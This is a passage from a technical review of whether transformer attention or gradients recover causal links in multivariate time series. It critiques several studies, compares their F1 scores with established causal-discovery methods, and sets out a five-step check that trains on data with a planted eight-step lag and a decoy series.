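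The assumption about the values is probably the weakest. Rohekar and colleagues justify it by the central limit theorem, but that theorem implies that sums are approximately normal, not that they are uncorrelated. By the last layer, the vectors at different positions share a lot of information. Attention sinks are also a problem. If two positions each put 0.8 of their weight on a sink and 0.2 on themselves, AAᵀ gives them a correlation of 0.94, even if the sink's value is close to zero. This correlation disappears when the analysis accounts for the sink, so leaving the sink out would create a false link.

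Rohekar and colleagues used the method to find small sets of words that change a classifier's decision when masked, but did not test it on data with a known causal graph. For film reviews of 60 tokens, the sets averaged 3.5 words, compared with 6.4 and 13.1 for two methods that use attention weights more directly. These results are evidence about the classifier, not about causal relationships in the reviews.

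### Tests with known causes

Wang and colleagues did use known causes. They simulated systems in which each variable had about three causes at various lags, trained transformers to forecast them, and ranked possible causes with a gradient-based method. They kept the top three for each variable. The table gives F1, averaged over three seeds, for this method and for three established ones:

| Simulated data | Transformer, gradients | PCMCI | DYNOTEARS | VAR-LiNGAM | Random |
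|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 variables, lags up to 5 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Linear, lags up to 50 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Nonlinear, 25 variables | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Linear, 10 hidden variables | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Linear, causes change between 10 periods | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

These scores are for graphs extracted from gradients, but Wang and colleagues also extracted graphs from raw attention. The attention graphs revealed little about the causes in four-layer models. In one-layer models, they were much more accurate and agreed better with the gradient graphs. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to deeper layers mixing information from different positions.

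The rule of keeping three causes explains the drop with hidden variables, which the paper attributes to false links. Judging by the published error counts, the method reported about 30 links each time, while the number of true links among the visible variables fell from about 27 to 13. The method found all the true links in both cases, so no ranking could have scored higher under that rule. The result therefore doesn't show how much hidden variables harm the ranking.

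The success is not specific to transformers either. A convolutional network did about as well in many of the simulations, and a simple two-layer network beat the transformer on two of the three more realistic datasets. The success seems to come from combining a good forecaster with gradients, which undercuts the paper's title.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery with Inverted Self-attention for Multivariate Time Series*, use attention weights more directly, with whole variables as nodes. They replace softmax with sparsemax, which can give weights of exactly zero, and add up the weights for each pair of variables during training. They keep the pairs with the largest totals, then shuffle each proposed cause and check whether the forecast gets worse. The F1 scores below include TCDF, an older method that also uses attention:

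| Dataset | Liu and colleagues | PCMCI | TCDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hénon maps (chaotic) | 0.857 | 0.799 | 0.737 |
| Simulated finance | 0.586 | 0.556 | 0.387 |
| Lorenz-96 (weather-like) | 0.769 | 0.712 | 0.714 |
| Simulated brain scans | 0.837 | 0.792 | 0.780 |

The leads are small. On the Hénon maps, the scores correspond to finding 9 of 11 true links, compared with 8 for PCMCI, and the paper does not report how much the scores vary across seeds. The scores also depend on the shuffling step, so they do not measure attention alone. Ordinary softmax lowered precision, which suggests that the standard attention matrix would be a worse guide to the true links.

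### Checking a model with a planted lag

To interpret the edges of a particular forecaster, one can train a model of the same design on data with a known dependency. *Exploring the Potential of Probabilistic Transformer for Time Series Modeling* (2026) offers three pairs of series to start with, in which the target follows the source eight steps later.

Its data serve a different purpose, however, and have two drawbacks for checking edges. First, one source is a wave with a period of 24 steps, so its value 32 steps ago is nearly as informative as its value eight steps ago, and the target's own past is informative too. A model could therefore forecast well without using the planted edge. Second, the model must forecast 96 steps at once, but the input contains the relevant source value for only the first eight.

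Independent random noise makes a better source. Let x_t be noise with variance 1, and define

y_t = x_(t−8) + noise, z_t = x_(t−3) + noise,

where both added noises are independent and have variance 0.25. Here x causes y, while z is a decoy. Its value five steps ago helps to predict y but has no effect on it. The check then has five steps:

1. Train the model to forecast y from all three series, with at least five random seeds and the same settings as the real model. Train a control on data where x and z come from a different simulation than y.
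2. Check the forecasts before looking at attention. The best possible mean squared error is 0.25 with x, 0.45 with only the decoy and 1.25 with neither. If the error stays near 1.25, the model has not learned the dependency, and a missing edge says nothing about attention.
3. Look for the edge at the right position. A model that forecasts the next step produces y_(t+1) at position t, so the planted value is seven steps back, not eight. Average the weights over many inputs and compare them with the control, since sinks and a preference for recent steps appear there too.
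4. Choose the head on one set of inputs and test it on another. With 16 heads and 96 possible positions, the chance that at least one head ranks the planted position first by luck is about 15%. Head numbers mean nothing across seeds, so look for the edge in any head.
5. Remove x from the input and train again. The best predictor of y is now the decoy.

An attention-free method is also worth running on the same data. *ATEMPO* (2026) estimates transfer entropy, which measures how much information a source's past provides about a target beyond the target's own history. On datasets with known lags, it identified the lag with 0.98 accuracy.

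If the planted edge appears in every seed and not in the control, attention can reveal this kind of dependency in this design. If it appears in only some seeds although all of them forecast equally well, the model can do without that edge, and a missing edge in the real data is weak evidence that two steps are unrelated. When x is absent, a good forecaster should have a strong edge from z, and an edge in real data would look the same if nobody had measured the true cause.
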